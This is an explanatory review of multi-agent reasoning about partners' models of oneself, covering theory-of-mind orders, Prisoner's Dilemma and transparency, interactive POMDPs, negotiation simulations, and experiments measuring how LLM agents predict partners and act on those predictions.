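# How AI agents reason about other agents' models of them, and what this does to cooperation

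## Agents that model one another: the basic ideas

Two cars approach each other on a road barely wide enough for both. They will collide unless one driver takes the north verge and the other the south. Each driver has to predict what the other will do, and the other is predicting too, so the right choice depends on what the other driver expects. *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (Mu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses a case like this to introduce a problem that it then measures in software agents. The same problem arises whenever agents (people, firms or computer programs that choose what to do) act on predictions of one another. Game theorists have worked on it since the mid-twentieth century, and AI researchers study it as agent modelling.

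An agent whose partner is also modelling it faces three questions that are easy to confuse: what its partner will do, what its partner expects it to do, and how that expectation should change its own choice. Much of the work on machines that interpret behaviour has treated other agents as if they had no expectations about the machine. In *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, Albrecht and Stone (2018) found that most methods for inferring an agent's plans from its actions assume that the agent does not know it is being modelled. *MultiMind* (2025) reports a similar gap in programs for Werewolf, a party game in which some players hide their identity. Most of these programs tried to work out who the other players were, but not what those players believed about the program itself.

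### Theory of mind and its orders

Theory of mind means attributing beliefs, goals and intentions to another agent and using them to predict what it will do. Verbrugge (2013), in *Logic in the Lab*, counts its orders from zero. Order 0 concerns facts about the world, and each higher order models reasoning of the order below. Suppose two drivers must take different verges, and the north verge looks slightly wider. An order-0 driver ignores the other driver's mind and goes north. An order-1 driver assumes that her partner is order 0 and will go north, so she goes south. An order-2 driver assumes that her partner is order 1, expects her to go north and will therefore go south, so she goes north.

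Thinking further ahead does not make a driver safer here, because order 2 chooses the same verge as order 0 and the two collide. Two drivers of the same order also collide, so only neighbouring orders pass safely. Mu and colleagues gave fixed orders to agents running on language models (the text-generating systems behind chatbots) and had them play a repeated game with the same structure, worth 5 points a round when their choices differed and nothing when they matched. When the agents could see only their partner's previous move, every pair of neighbouring orders earned the maximum of 75 points and every other pair earned 0.

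That game mostly repeats the arithmetic of the verges example, so the harder tasks are better evidence. In one of them, two agents had to cross a grid without blocking each other. Pairs of agents whose orders of reasoning differed by one finished in about 6 steps. The other pairs averaged between 23 and 30 steps, and 30 was the cutoff for a failed run.

Counting layers of "I think that you think" can also mislead. Say Ann, Ben and Carla stand together and watch someone put a key in a drawer. The question "where does Ann think Ben thinks Carla thinks the key is?" has three layers, but it can be answered from the one event they all saw. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (2026) proposes an "effective order", which depends on how many distinct events the successive layers are based on. A question has full effective order only if each layer is based on a different event.

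### Policies, types and the partner's model

An agent's policy is the rule that determines what it does in each situation. The partner's model of the agent is what the partner believes the agent will do, and this belief can be wrong. For example, a driver may have decided to take the south verge while the oncoming driver is certain she will go north.

Inferring an agent's whole policy takes many observations, so a partner may instead assume that the agent belongs to one of a few types. A type is a hidden, lasting characteristic, such as "always reciprocates". The partner starts with a probability for each type and revises it as the agent acts. Suppose the partner considers the agent equally likely to be a reciprocator, which opens with a cooperative move 90% of the time, or an opportunist, which does so 20% of the time. If the agent opens cooperatively, the probability that it is a reciprocator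 rises, by Bayes's rule, from 50% to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.10), or about 82%. Albrecht and Stone note that a partner can often identify the right type this way after only a few observations, provided that its list includes that type or one much like it. An opportunist that can do the same calculation therefore has a reason to open cooperatively.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma

On the narrow road both drivers gain if each can read the other. The Prisoner's Dilemma is the standard example of a harder case. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row in 1950, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) recounts, and Albert Tucker later supplied the story of two prisoners in separate cells, each with an offer of leniency for confessing and so helping to convict the other. Each player either cooperates (with the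 other player, that is, by staying silent) or defects. With the standard payoffs, the agent's first, the outcomes are:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Agent defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

*Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies* describes 5, 3, 1 and 0 as the most common payoff values in the literature. Any numbers in the same order make a Prisoner's Dilemma, but the choice of numbers affects how people play. *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* cites experiments by Anatol Rapoport and Al Chammah in which cooperation ranged from 26.8% to 77.4% across seven sets of payoffs. Calculations with 5, 3, 1 and 0 can therefore illustrate an argument, but they don't predict how often anyone will cooperate.

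In the one-shot game, the players choose once, at the same time, and never meet again. If the partner cooperates with probability p, the agent earns 3p on average by cooperating and 5p + (1 − p) = 1 + 4p by defecting. Defecting therefore earns 1 + p more, which is positive for every possible p, so a better forecast of the partner would not change the agent's decision.

An agent's best reply is the choice with the highest payoff for that agent, given what its partner does. Defection is the best reply to either move. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. Mutual defection is the only one here, although both players would prefer mutual cooperation. The road example has two equilibria in which the cars pass, one for each way of dividing the verges between them, and the difficulty is settling on the same one.

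The case for defection uses the same p in both sums, and so assumes that the partner's choice cannot depend on the agent's. If the partner were certain to do whatever the agent did, the agent would be comparing 3 with 1 and should cooperate. Accurate prediction alone does not make the partner match the agent's choice. A partner that correctly foresees cooperation, and cares only about its own payoff, will defect and get 5. For cooperation to be the better choice, the partner has to match what the agent does, and it needs a reason to do so.

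Repeating the game can give players a reason to cooperate, because a policy can then depend on everything that has happened so far. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) describes the "grim trigger" policy, which cooperates until someone defects and then defects for ever. Suppose both players follow it in a game with no last round, and each round counts γ times as much as the one before, with γ below 1. With the standard Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs, continued cooperation is worth 3/(1 − γ). Defecting now brings 5 in this round and 1 in every later round, which is worth 5 + γ/(1 − γ). Cooperation is therefore at least as good whenever γ is one half or more.

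This breaks down when the players know which round is last. Nothing follows that round, so both defect in it. They then have no future cooperation to protect in the round before, so they defect there too, and the same reasoning applies all the way back to the first round. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this argument requires a great deal of certainty. A slight chance that the partner is not a relentless defector can make cooperation rational. Even an agent with no such doubts can rationally cooperate, purely because there is a slight chance that its partner believes it has them.

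### Where a partner's model comes from

A partner can learn about an agent from the agent's past actions, from messages, and from direct inspection or knowledge of the agent's identity.

A reputation is a model of an agent based on its past actions. Those actions need interpreting, because an agent that once refused to cooperate may be selfish, may have been responding to an earlier defection, or may have meant to cooperate and slipped. *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind* argues that telling these apart requires judging what the agent believed at the time, including what it believed about the player it refused. A partner that cannot judge this will punish agents that refused to cooperate only in response to a defection.

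Messages include an agent's own promises and what third parties say about it. They are weak evidence because they take little effort to send, so a liar can promise to cooperate as easily as an honest agent can. A partner can learn from third-party reports about dealings it never saw, but it has to trust whoever made them. Albrecht and Stone describe programs that estimate another agent's trustworthiness by combining direct experience with such reports. Some also consider the other agent's role and social relations.

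Direct inspection means reading an agent's program or running it to see what it does. A partner that knows the agent is an exact copy of itself can predict the agent without inspection, because it can expect the agent to do whatever it does, even if the two have never met. Philosophers disagree about whether an agent should cooperate with its copy. Under evidential decision theory, the agent should treat its own choice as evidence about the copy's, which again makes the comparison 3 against 1. Under causal decision theory, the same p belongs in both sums because the agent's choice does not cause the copy's, so defection wins as before.

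### Transparency

Transparency is how much of an agent's actual policy its partner can learn before acting. It can be full, partial or absent. It differs from the accuracy of the partner's prediction, and one can tell them apart by asking what the partner would expect if the agent quietly changed its policy. Suppose a partner believes that nine in ten agents of a certain kind cooperate, and so expects this one to cooperate. That prediction may be right even though the agent is not transparent. If the agent switched to defection, the partner would still expect cooperation, because its information never depended on the agent's actual policy.

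Standard game theory assumes that players are opaque, meaning that one player's change of strategy does not affect the other's choice. In *Game Theory with Translucent Players*, Halpern and Pass (2013) dropped this assumption and allowed a player to believe that if she switched strategies, the other player would switch too. They found that translucent players can reach much better outcomes than opaque ones. *Translucent Players* (2016) gives an example in which partial transparency is measured by α, the probability that the partner detects a switch and responds to it. Nobody supposes that people are fully transparent, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that firms and governments may come closer because they may have to deliberate in public before they act.

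Transparency can also be one-sided or mutual. One-sided transparency can help an agent in a Prisoner's Dilemma where its partner moves first. If the partner cannot see the agent's policy, it will expect the agent to respond to cooperation by defecting, since the agent would rather get 5 than 3. The partner will therefore defect, and both will get 1. If the partner can see that the agent will copy its move and cannot abandon this policy later, it will cooperate, because it gets 3 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. Both will then get 3. Transparency helps the agent here only because its policy is conditional and it cannot back out. If the agent were equally transparent but always cooperated, the partner would defect and the agent would get 0.

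Mutual transparency adds a complication because each policy may refer to the other. If one player's rule is "do the same as my partner" and the other's is "do the opposite of mine", no pair of moves satisfies both. If both players follow "do the same as my partner", mutual cooperation and mutual defection each satisfy the rules, which don't determine which outcome occurs. Programs that read each other's code need a way to resolve this circularity, and the theory of program equilibrium offers several.

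### An old practice in new agents

People have always managed what others think of them. In 1956, the sociologist Erving Goffman provided a vocabulary for studying this when he compared social life to theatre and described how people control the impressions they make. Sociologists call this impression management, and it includes excuses, flattery and choosing what to post online. Economists approached the subject through incentives. In their models of repeated games, a firm that undercuts a rival must consider how the rival will respond later. In their models of signalling, an agent reveals its type by taking an action that another type would not find worth imitating.

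An AI agent's partner may be able to copy it, rehearse a negotiation against the copy to learn how it would behave, and then wipe the copy's memory, which nobody can do with a human negotiator. Conitzer and Oesterheld work through one consequence of this using the trust game. The first player can give the second player $10, which is tripled to $30, and the second player then chooses how much to return. A selfish second player returns nothing, so a first player who expects this gives nothing, and both miss the chance to gain.

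But suppose the first player can simulate the second before deciding. A program that receives $30 then cannot be sure the money is real. It may be in the simulation, where returning a good share would persuade the first player to hand over real money, or it may be the real second player, with nothing more to gain by being generous. What it should do depends on how likely it thinks it is to be in a simulation, which depends on how often the first player runs one.

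## Nested models: how an agent represents a partner that is modelling it

A driver who thinks "he expects me to go north" has a model of the other driver that contains a model of herself. That inner model may contain another model of the other driver, and so on without limit, so an agent with limited time has to stop after some number of layers. The simplest method fixes that number in advance and produces a single forecast of the partner's action. In a more general method, the agent assigns a probability to each of several possible partners, some of which are modelling the agent in turn, and revises these probabilities as the game goes on.

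### The recursion

Economists call the simple method level-k reasoning, where k is the order. For k above 0, an order-k agent works out the move aₖ₋₁ that an order-(k − 1) agent would make in its partner's position, then plays the best reply, aₖ. To predict the partner's move, it needs to know what the partner expects, so it simulates itself at order k − 2. The simulations continue down to an order-0 agent, which does not simulate a partner.

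The higher orders therefore all depend on how order 0 behaves, which the designer has to choose. One common choice resembles fictitious play, a procedure that Albrecht and Stone trace to 1951, in which each player treats the frequencies of the other's past moves as the other's policy. De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2013) gave their order-0 agents a rule of this kind for rock-paper-scissors in *How much does it help to know what she knows you know?*

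Suppose both players in a game of rock-paper-scissors have mostly played paper. An order-0 agent expects more paper and plays scissors. An order-1 agent sees that it has mostly played paper itself, expects its opponent to answer with scissors, and plays rock. An order-2 agent expects rock and plays paper. An order-3 agent expects paper and plays scissors, the same move as the order-0 agent. The best replies to the three moves form a cycle, so adding three layers of reasoning can lead to the same choice.

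The agents in these simulations forecast the opponent's move at every order up to their limit and weight each forecast by how accurate it has been. In one example, the agent estimates from past play that its opponent will choose rock with probability 50%, paper 30% and scissors 20%. On that forecast alone, its best move is paper, which gains 0.3 points on average if a win counts 1 and a loss −1. But the agent also estimates that its opponent expects it to play rock with probability 40%, paper 50% and scissors 10%. An opponent with those expectations would play paper, so the agent's best reply under this order-1 forecast is scissors. If the agent puts 90% of its confidence in the order-1 forecast, the combined probability that the opponent plays paper is 93%, and scissors is clearly the better move. The two moves are equally good when that confidence is one third, and below that paper is better.

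### A belief about the world and the partner together

A real agent may be unsure about the state of the world as well as about its partner. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2005), in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings*, put both kinds of uncertainty into one calculation. They started from the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard model of one agent planning in a world it cannot fully see. The agent assigns a probability to each possible state of the world and revises those probabilities after every action, based on what it observes. It chooses the action with the highest expected reward, including future rewards.

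The running example is a game with two doors, one hiding a tiger and the other a prize. Opening the prize door gives a reward of 10, and opening the tiger's door gives −100. The agent can also listen for a growl, which gives −1, and it hears the growl from the correct side 85% of the time. When only one move remains, opening a door is better than listening if the agent is more than 90% sure where the tiger is. One growl from the left makes it 85% sure that the tiger is there. Two growls from the left make it 97% sure, and opening the right-hand door then gives an average reward of about 6.7.

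In the two-player version, a second player can also open doors, and the tiger moves to a random door whenever anyone opens one. An ordinary POMDP has to treat this player as noise in the environment. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi set the noise so that each door has a 10% chance of opening on every turn, which means the tiger may have moved between the first growl and the second. After two growls, the agent is 95% sure where the tiger is and opening is worth about 4.8, so it still opens a door.

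But a fixed 20% chance of disturbance can obscure large differences between partners. If the second player never touches a door, opening still gains the original 6.7 on average. If it opens a door on every turn, the first growl carries no information, the agent is only 85% sure, and opening loses 6.5 on average, while listening would lose 1. The agent needs to find out which partner it has, but it can't learn this with a fixed rate of noise, however many turns they play.

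The interactive POMDP, or I-POMDP, lets an agent represent a partner that is modelling it. The agent assigns a probability to each pair of a world state and a model of the partner. Some of these models are crude, such as one that gives every action the same probability. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi call the richer ones intentional. An intentional model describes a partner that has its own preferences, view of the world and beliefs, and chooses the best action it can find given all of these. The partner's beliefs can include beliefs about the agent, so the agent's model of the partner can contain the partner's model of the agent.

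Say the agent takes action aᵢ and observes oᵢ. Its new probability for world state s′ and partner model m′ is proportional to the following product, summed over every earlier state s, earlier model m and possible partner action aⱼ:

b(s, m) × P(aⱼ | m) × P(s′ | s, aᵢ, aⱼ) × P(oᵢ | s′, aᵢ, aⱼ) × P(m′ | m, s′, aᵢ, aⱼ)

The term b(s, m) is the agent's old belief. P(aⱼ | m) is the probability that a partner described by model m would take action aⱼ, which the agent finds for an intentional model by solving the partner's planning problem. The next two terms cover how the joint action changes the world and how well the result fits what the agent observed. The last term, which has no counterpart in a single-agent POMDP, covers how the partner revises its beliefs after its own observation, a revision the agent has to simulate. Because this term also depends on the agent's own action aᵢ, an I-POMDP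 agent can compare its options partly by what each would lead the partner to believe.

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi found that plans made this way are never worse than comparable POMDP plans and are usually better. They also saw the method as filling a gap in equilibrium analysis. The narrow road has two Nash equilibria, and the definition of a Nash equilibrium gives no basis for choosing between them or for deciding what to do when the other driver departs from both. An I-POMDP agent predicts what its partner will do and chooses a response to that prediction, so it always has a way to choose an action. But the prediction depends on the agent's initial probabilities, and two agents whose initial probabilities are badly matched may still collide. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi left open which equilibria, if any, such agents would reach.

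### What it costs to stop

If the partner may hold beliefs about the agent's beliefs about the partner's beliefs, and so on without limit, programs can approximate the optimal plan more and more closely, but none can compute it exactly. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi therefore defined a version with finite nesting. An agent at depth 0 has beliefs only about the world and treats everyone else as noise, while an agent at depth k models its partners as having depth k − 1 or less.

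Limiting the depth of nesting makes the problem finite, but it builds in a mistake, because every agent assumes that it reasons more deeply than its partner. When two depth-2 agents meet, each assigns zero probability to the other being depth-2, and Bayes's rule cannot raise a probability from zero no matter how much evidence arrives. Each agent therefore settles on the shallower model that best fits its partner's behaviour. This may do no harm, because a wrong model can still predict the partner's moves correctly. But it does a great deal of harm on the narrow road, where drivers of equal depth choose the same verge.

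Standard game theory avoids this mistake by assuming that the players are rational, know that they are, know that they know, and so on forever. In rock-paper-scissors, this leads both players to choose at random. The answer is consistent, but it is an odd description of limited agents facing other limited agents.

Each extra level of nesting also multiplies the computation. To predict an intentional partner's actions, an agent must solve that partner's planning problem, which may in turn require solving a problem for each model of the agent that the partner considers possible. With ten models at each level, depth 1 means ten such problems, depth 2 a hundred and depth 3 a thousand. The computation also grows over time, because the agent cannot hear what its partner hears. If the partner hears one of two growls on each turn, after ten turns it could have heard any of 1,024 sequences. Perez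 Barrenechea (2007), in *Anytime Point Based Approximations for Interactive POMDPs*, judged exact solutions infeasible outside the simplest settings and developed an approximation that plans from a limited set of beliefs.

Several other approaches are related to the I-POMDP. Gmytrasiewicz had earlier developed the Recursive Modeling Method with Edmund Durfee, which also nests models. The I-POMDP added belief updating and planning over a sequence of moves. Influence diagrams represent the same kind of problem as a graph of decisions, chance events and payoffs, and versions for incomplete information can represent players who disagree about what game they are in. A planner from 2025 keeps the agent's beliefs separate from those it attributes to its partner. It uses active inference, a theory in which agents act to reduce uncertainty and bring about the observations they prefer.

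### Whether depth pays

Extra layers take more computation, so it matters whether they improve an agent's results. They should help most in games where one player's gain is the other's loss, because the agent benefits directly from reasoning one step further than its opponent. The 2013 simulations by de Weerd and colleagues covered four such games. Agents of orders 1 and 2 clearly beat opponents of lower order, but order 3 added little further advantage.

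The gains also tailed off in two other games, so the circle of best replies in rock-paper-scissors cannot be the whole reason. One game had five moves, each of which lost to exactly one other, so the circle took five steps to close. In the other, the players bid numbered tokens over five rounds and had to plan ahead.

A player in these games can also avoid being modelled by choosing at random. This guarantees an average score of zero, whatever its opponent does, but gives up any chance of exploiting the opponent's habits. De Weerd and colleagues point to a rock-paper-scissors contest for computer programs, where random play earned only an average result. The winner in 2000 looked for patterns in its opponents' moves and allowed for the possibility that they were doing the same to it.

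Negotiation is more complicated, because the two sides have to create a gain before they can compete for it. In *Negotiating with other minds* (de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, 2015), simulated agents played Colored Trails, a board game in which a player needs chips of particular colours to move towards a goal. Players took turns proposing exchanges of chips, and neither knew the other's goal at first. An order-0 agent learned from experience which offers its partner tended to accept. An order-1 agent inferred its partner's probable goal from the partner's offers. An order-2 agent took into account that its own offers revealed its goal in the same way, and it could choose an offer to make the goal clear or to obscure it.

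Two order-0 agents could do very well together, but only if both adjusted their expectations when an offer failed. Each did better individually by adjusting more slowly than its partner. When neither adjusted at all, both repeated their opening demands and the talks failed. The paper compares this situation to a Prisoner's Dilemma. Replacing one of them with an order-1 agent, which models its partner, prevented the breakdown, but the stubborn order-0 partner then took the larger share.

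An order-2 agent usually did better than an order-1 partner, even when its assumptions about how fast the partner learned were wrong. Two order-2 agents split the gains about evenly, and the speed of adjustment that was best for each was also best for the pair. Against an order-0 partner, however, an order-2 agent earned no more than an order-1 agent did. The highest joint score of two order-2 agents was also lower than that of two order-0 agents, partly because the order-2 agents spent rounds making offers they expected their partner to reject. The benefit of order 2 was stability, and the simulations gave no evidence that theory of mind by itself increases the joint score.

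In the same study, 27 students negotiated with the programs, playing eight games against each order. On average, the students outscored the order-0 program by 60 points and fell 50 points behind the order-1 program, where an unused chip is worth 50 points. Their scores did not differ significantly from the order-2 program's. Against that program, they also tended to come closest to outcomes that neither side could improve without hurting the other. The ranking is tentative because there were so few participants, but it fits the simulations, in which two sides that each account for the other's model of them tend to reach a workable deal.

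The gains extended one order further in a version with a single round of offers. *Higher-order theory of mind is especially useful in unpredictable negotiations* (de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, 2022) describes a game in which two bidders each made one offer to a third player, the responder, who took the better offer or neither. Bidders gained from first-, second- and third-order theory of mind, but the fourth order added nothing. The second and third orders helped only if the rival bidder was also using theory of mind. The third order raised the reasoner's score without changing the responder's.

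Much of the benefit of the bidders' extra reasoning went to the responder. When the board and goals stayed the same from game to game and both bidders moved from order 0 to order 2, each bidder's average gain fell slightly, from 15.0 points to 14.4, while the responder's rose from 21.4 to 28.1. Each bidder had become better at predicting and improving on its rival's offer, so they bid against each other more effectively.

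The 2022 simulations also measured how much an agent gains by modelling a partner's mind in an unfamiliar situation. With a fixed board, an order-1 bidder facing an order-0 rival gained 16.8 points, compared with 14.8 for an order-0 bidder. With a new board, new chips and new goals in every game, the order-1 bidder gained 22.0 and its order-0 rival gained nothing. The contrast is partly due to how de Weerd and colleagues built the order-0 agent. It started out believing that the responder would accept anything and learned separately for each board, so on a new board it asked for all the chips. The order-0 agents of 2015 also met a new board in every game, but they grouped offers by how many chips changed hands, and they negotiated quite successfully. The value of a theory of mind therefore depends a good deal on how capable the order-0 competitor is.

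Across the simulations, the useful limit is order 2 or 3. *Agent-based models for higher-order theory of mind* (de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, 2014) also reported diminishing returns above order 2 in a trading game. People do not seem to go much deeper, so an agent that assumes a very deep partner will usually overestimate its partner's depth. The 2022 paper cites one estimate that players of one-shot games average about 1.5 steps of reasoning, and another nearer 0.5.

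### When two depths fit together

In a game of pure coordination, success depends on how the two agents' depths of reasoning combine, and being the deeper reasoner has no value in itself. The 2015 negotiation paper describes work by Devaine and colleagues that let populations of reasoners evolve. Only the deepest reasoners survived in a game of hide-and-seek, whereas the population in a coordination game settled at two thirds order-2 agents and one third order-1 agents.

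Experiments published by Mu and colleagues in March 2026 illustrate this with language models. Two agents running on LLaMA-3.3-70B-Instruct played a 15-round game in which each chose A or B and the aim was to choose differently. Each pairing played 30 times. Every run began with both agents having just chosen the same option, because about half the runs would otherwise have started coordinated by luck, and pairs that start coordinated tend to stay so. Pairs whose orders differed by one scored 75, and all other pairs scored 0.

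When agents remember only one round, the whole result follows from how agents of each order act after a clash. Suppose both agents have just chosen A.

| Order | What the agent expects its partner to do | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing new: it reacts to the partner's A | Switches to B |
| 1 | Switch to B, as an order-0 agent would | Stays with A |
| 2 | Stay with A, as an order-1 agent would | Switches to B |

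Two order-1 agents each expect the other to move out of the way, so both stay. The next round starts from the same position and both reason the same way, so they stay again, fifteen times in a row. Neither can learn from the failure, because it has only one model of its partner and that model is wrong. Two order-0 agents instead fail by switching to B together, then back to A together, and so on, as do an order-0 agent and an order-2 agent. When an order-1 agent meets an order-0 or order-2 agent, one moves and the other stays. Under the rule for every order, both agents then repeat what they did.

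Scores of 75 and 0 suggest that the language models carried out the prescribed reasoning almost without error. Mu and colleagues built each order of reasoning into the agent's structure, with one component forecasting the partner's move and another choosing a reply. The scores therefore provide little evidence of the order at which a language model reasons when no order is prescribed, which other tests measure.

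The result was slightly less clear when agents had a longer memory, in the form of a running count of their partner's choices. The pairs that had scored 0 now averaged between about 12 and 22 points, except for the pair of order-1 agents, which still scored 0. Agents that kept switching in step had chosen A and B about equally often, so the count didn't clearly favour either option, and an occasional random choice broke the pattern.

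The difference also appeared in more complicated tasks. In a narrow grid where one agent had to step away from its own goal to let the other pass, pairs with neighbouring orders finished in about 7 or 8 steps, and nearly all other pairs ran into the 30-step limit. In a version of the video game Overcooked, where two cooks share a kitchen and deliver onion soup, pairs with neighbouring orders took 44 to 51 steps. The other pairs averaged 84 to 100 steps, and the limit was 100.

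### Estimating the partner's order

An agent that meets strangers cannot count on being one order away from them, so Mu and colleagues built an adaptive agent that tries to learn its partner's order. In every round, it simulates partners of orders 0, 1 and 2 to predict what each would do. It chooses one of these predictions, plays the best reply to it, and then compares all three with what the partner did. The agent only has to learn which of the three orders produces the partner's policy, rather than learn the entire policy.

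Two rules for choosing the forecast were tried. Follow-the-Leader uses whichever order has made the fewest wrong forecasts so far. Hedge picks an order at random, with probabilities proportional to weights. All the weights start at 1, and each wrong forecast multiplies that order's weight by 1/e (about 0.37), so Hedge favours the orders that have done well but still tries the others. Even if the partner changes its behaviour, Hedge's expected mistakes over T rounds with N candidate orders exceed those of the best single order by at most an amount that grows like √(T log N), so the excess per round shrinks towards zero.

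Both rules worked well against partners of fixed order. Follow-the-Leader scored the full 75 with partners of order 0 or 2 and exactly 70 with partners of order 1. One would expect this 5-point loss if it starts by assuming an order-0 partner. It and the order-1 partner would both stay put and lose one round. After that, only the order-1 forecast would have made no errors, so Follow-the-Leader would switch to it and the two would coordinate from then on. Hedge scored a little less, averaging between 70 and about 73, because it sometimes tries an order that the evidence already counts against.

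Two copies of the Follow-the-Leader agent scored 0 together. They begin with identical records, so both assume an order-0 partner, both stay, and they clash. Each then sees that the other stayed, concludes that its partner is order 1, and switches, so they clash again. Seeing the partner switch counts against order 1 and leaves the three orders tied. If ties go to order 0, the cycle starts over. The learning rule is sound as long as the partner's order is fixed, but here the partner is applying the same rule to the same evidence, so each copy adapts to an order the other has just abandoned.

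Two Hedge copies averaged about 68 points. They do well because each picks a forecast at random. With equal weights, each copy has a one-in-three chance of picking the order-1 forecast and switching; otherwise it stays. So in the first round, one copy switches and the other stays in four cases out of nine. Once that happens, all three forecasts are that the partner will repeat itself, and it no longer matters which one either copy picks. A score of 68 means that the pair lost fewer than one and a half rounds on average.

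The same gap appeared in the grid tasks. Two Follow-the-Leader copies needed about 21 steps in the easier grid and 27 in the narrow one, while two Hedge copies needed about 8 and 9. In Overcooked, both pairs took around 51 steps. Mu and colleagues attribute Hedge's advantage to its greater ability to explore, which matters most where two identical agents can get stuck making the same moves at the same time. This is a practical concern because many software agents may run the same model with the same instructions.

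The estimate's benefit is less certain with partners built in other ways. Mu and colleagues paired their agents in Overcooked with a planning program and with an agent trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error for reward). The adaptive agents mostly classified both as order 0. Across a mix of partners, the adaptive agents finished in an average of 48 or 49 steps, compared with 56 to 65 for agents of fixed order. But the reinforcement-learning agent, which had no explicit model of its partner's order, also averaged 49.

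Matching orders mattered less when Mu and colleagues added a third option to the choosing game. Each move now had two good replies instead of one, and two agents choosing at random would average 50 points out of 75. With a memory of one round, the pairs that had scored 0 now averaged between about 41 and 66. Neighbouring orders no longer guaranteed success either. An order-0 agent and an order-1 agent still reached about 74, but when the first player was order 1 and the second order 2, the average fell to 46.5, below chance. One likely reason is that "she will avoid A" no longer settles whether she will choose B or C, so an order-2 agent has to base its forecast on a guess. The researchers also raised the models' temperature, which controls how random their outputs are, from 0.1 to 0.9. Because both changes were made at once, the experiment does not show how much of the drop came from the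 extra option and how much from the noisier choices.

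## What language-model agents infer about partners and about themselves

Mu and colleagues told their language-model agents which order of reasoning to use. In ordinary use, an agent gets no such instruction and must infer what its partner knows, wants and expects from past moves or messages. Most early evidence that language models can do this came from questions about stories. In the classic false-belief test, a character sees an object go into a box and leaves the room, someone moves the object, and the subject says where the character will look for it. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that GPT-4 reached human level on such questions, and that critics thought the scores overstated its ability because its training text may have included the tests. These questions also require only a prediction and don't test whether a model can use it to choose a move, as an agent must.

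### Predicting a partner and acting on the prediction

Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, distinguish literal theory of mind, the ability to predict what another agent will do, from functional theory of mind, the ability to adapt one's own behaviour to that agent. They measure the first by the share of correct predictions and the second by regret, the number of points per round the agent loses compared with the best possible reply to its partner. *DialToM* (2026), a benchmark built from dialogues, uses the same distinction.

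In the simplest experiment, a language model played 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against a partner that made the same move every time. A win scored 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1. Regret is the average gap per round between the best possible score and the player's score, so choosing at random gives a regret of 1. Mixtral 8x7B predicted its partner's move correctly 96.7% of the time. If it had played the best reply to its own predictions, its regret would have been 0.05, but its actual regret was 0.54. LLaMA-2 70B predicted equally well and had a regret of 0.97, which is close to random play. A simple program that learned from past moves and payoffs had a regret of 0.08.

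Random play is a sensible defence against a clever opponent, but a poor choice against a partner that has played rock fifty times in a row. The models also did badly when they were told their partner's next move. When Riemer and colleagues gave LLaMA-3 70B this information, its regret was still 0.24. Adding an instruction to maximise its reward lowered this to 0.15. When they then removed the record of earlier rounds, regret rose to 1.28, worse than random, although the prompt still contained the partner's next move and the payoffs. The model seems to have relied on the history to find a winning move because it could not reliably work one out from the rules.

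Similar gaps appeared in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, but that evidence is weaker. Defection is the best reply to any fixed move, so a model that is reluctant to defect can have high regret whatever it predicts its partner will do.

The newest system in the main comparisons reversed the pattern. This 32-billion-parameter model, distilled from DeepSeek-R1, reasons in writing before it answers. Its regret against fixed partners in rock-paper-scissors was only 0.07, but its stated predictions were right just 64% of the time, so good play did not guarantee good prediction either. Its regret rose to 0.91 when the partner responded to its moves in the style of tit-for-tat.

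Later work looks for the point where models' choices stop following from their predictions. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) trained simple decoders to read hidden facts about a game, such as an opponent's card, from the internal activity of Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. The decoded beliefs were more accurate than the models' stated beliefs in four of five comparisons, and acting optimally on the decoded beliefs would have raised payoffs in about 95% of games. However, a decoder shows only that information is present in a model, which may be unable to use it. A decoder given only the raw record of moves did nearly as well at identifying the opponent's strategy.

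*Code Owns the Simulation, Jev Owns the Evaluation* (2026) examines the same gap between prediction and choice in one-shot games. When asked separately, an AI system called Jev predicted its opponent's equilibrium move correctly 90% of the time. It then chose its own move correctly in 32% of the games where its prediction was right and 35% of those where it was wrong, so the accuracy of the prediction made no visible difference. Its choices looked more like a habit of picking the move with the highest average payoff. Splitting the task, so that one call made the prediction and code passed it to a second call that chose the move, raised accuracy from 33% to 94% in a class of misleading games. Mixtral had gained much less from a similar step, in which its own predictions were written into the prompt, and still had a regret of 0.64 in rock-paper-scissors.

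### Knowing what others know

*Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (Ackerman, 2026) turns the false-belief story into a game in which the model is one of the characters. The model and a teammate play against two opponents. The model reads who put which objects into which containers and who left the room, and then learns which character will have to name the contents of one container. A correct answer earns that character's team a point. Before the answer, the model can pass without penalty, or it can tell someone what a container holds or ask someone, with a half-point penalty for either.

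| Task | What the model has to distinguish | Correct action |
|---|---|---|
| Teammate's knowledge | Whether the teammate saw the latest change | Tell the teammate if not, otherwise pass |
| True or false belief | Whether what the teammate saw before leaving is still true | Tell the teammate if not, otherwise pass |
| Teammate or opponent | Whether the other character involved is on its side | Ask or tell a teammate; with an opponent, pass (or lie if the opponent must answer) |
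| Self-knowledge | Whether the contents may have changed since it left | Ask the teammate if so, otherwise pass |

Choosing the same action every time scores 50% on each task. Ten people, recruited through online groups concerned with AI safety, did about equally well on all four tasks. Ackerman tested 28 models released since May 2024. In the hardest condition, the models had to give their action immediately, with no written reasoning.

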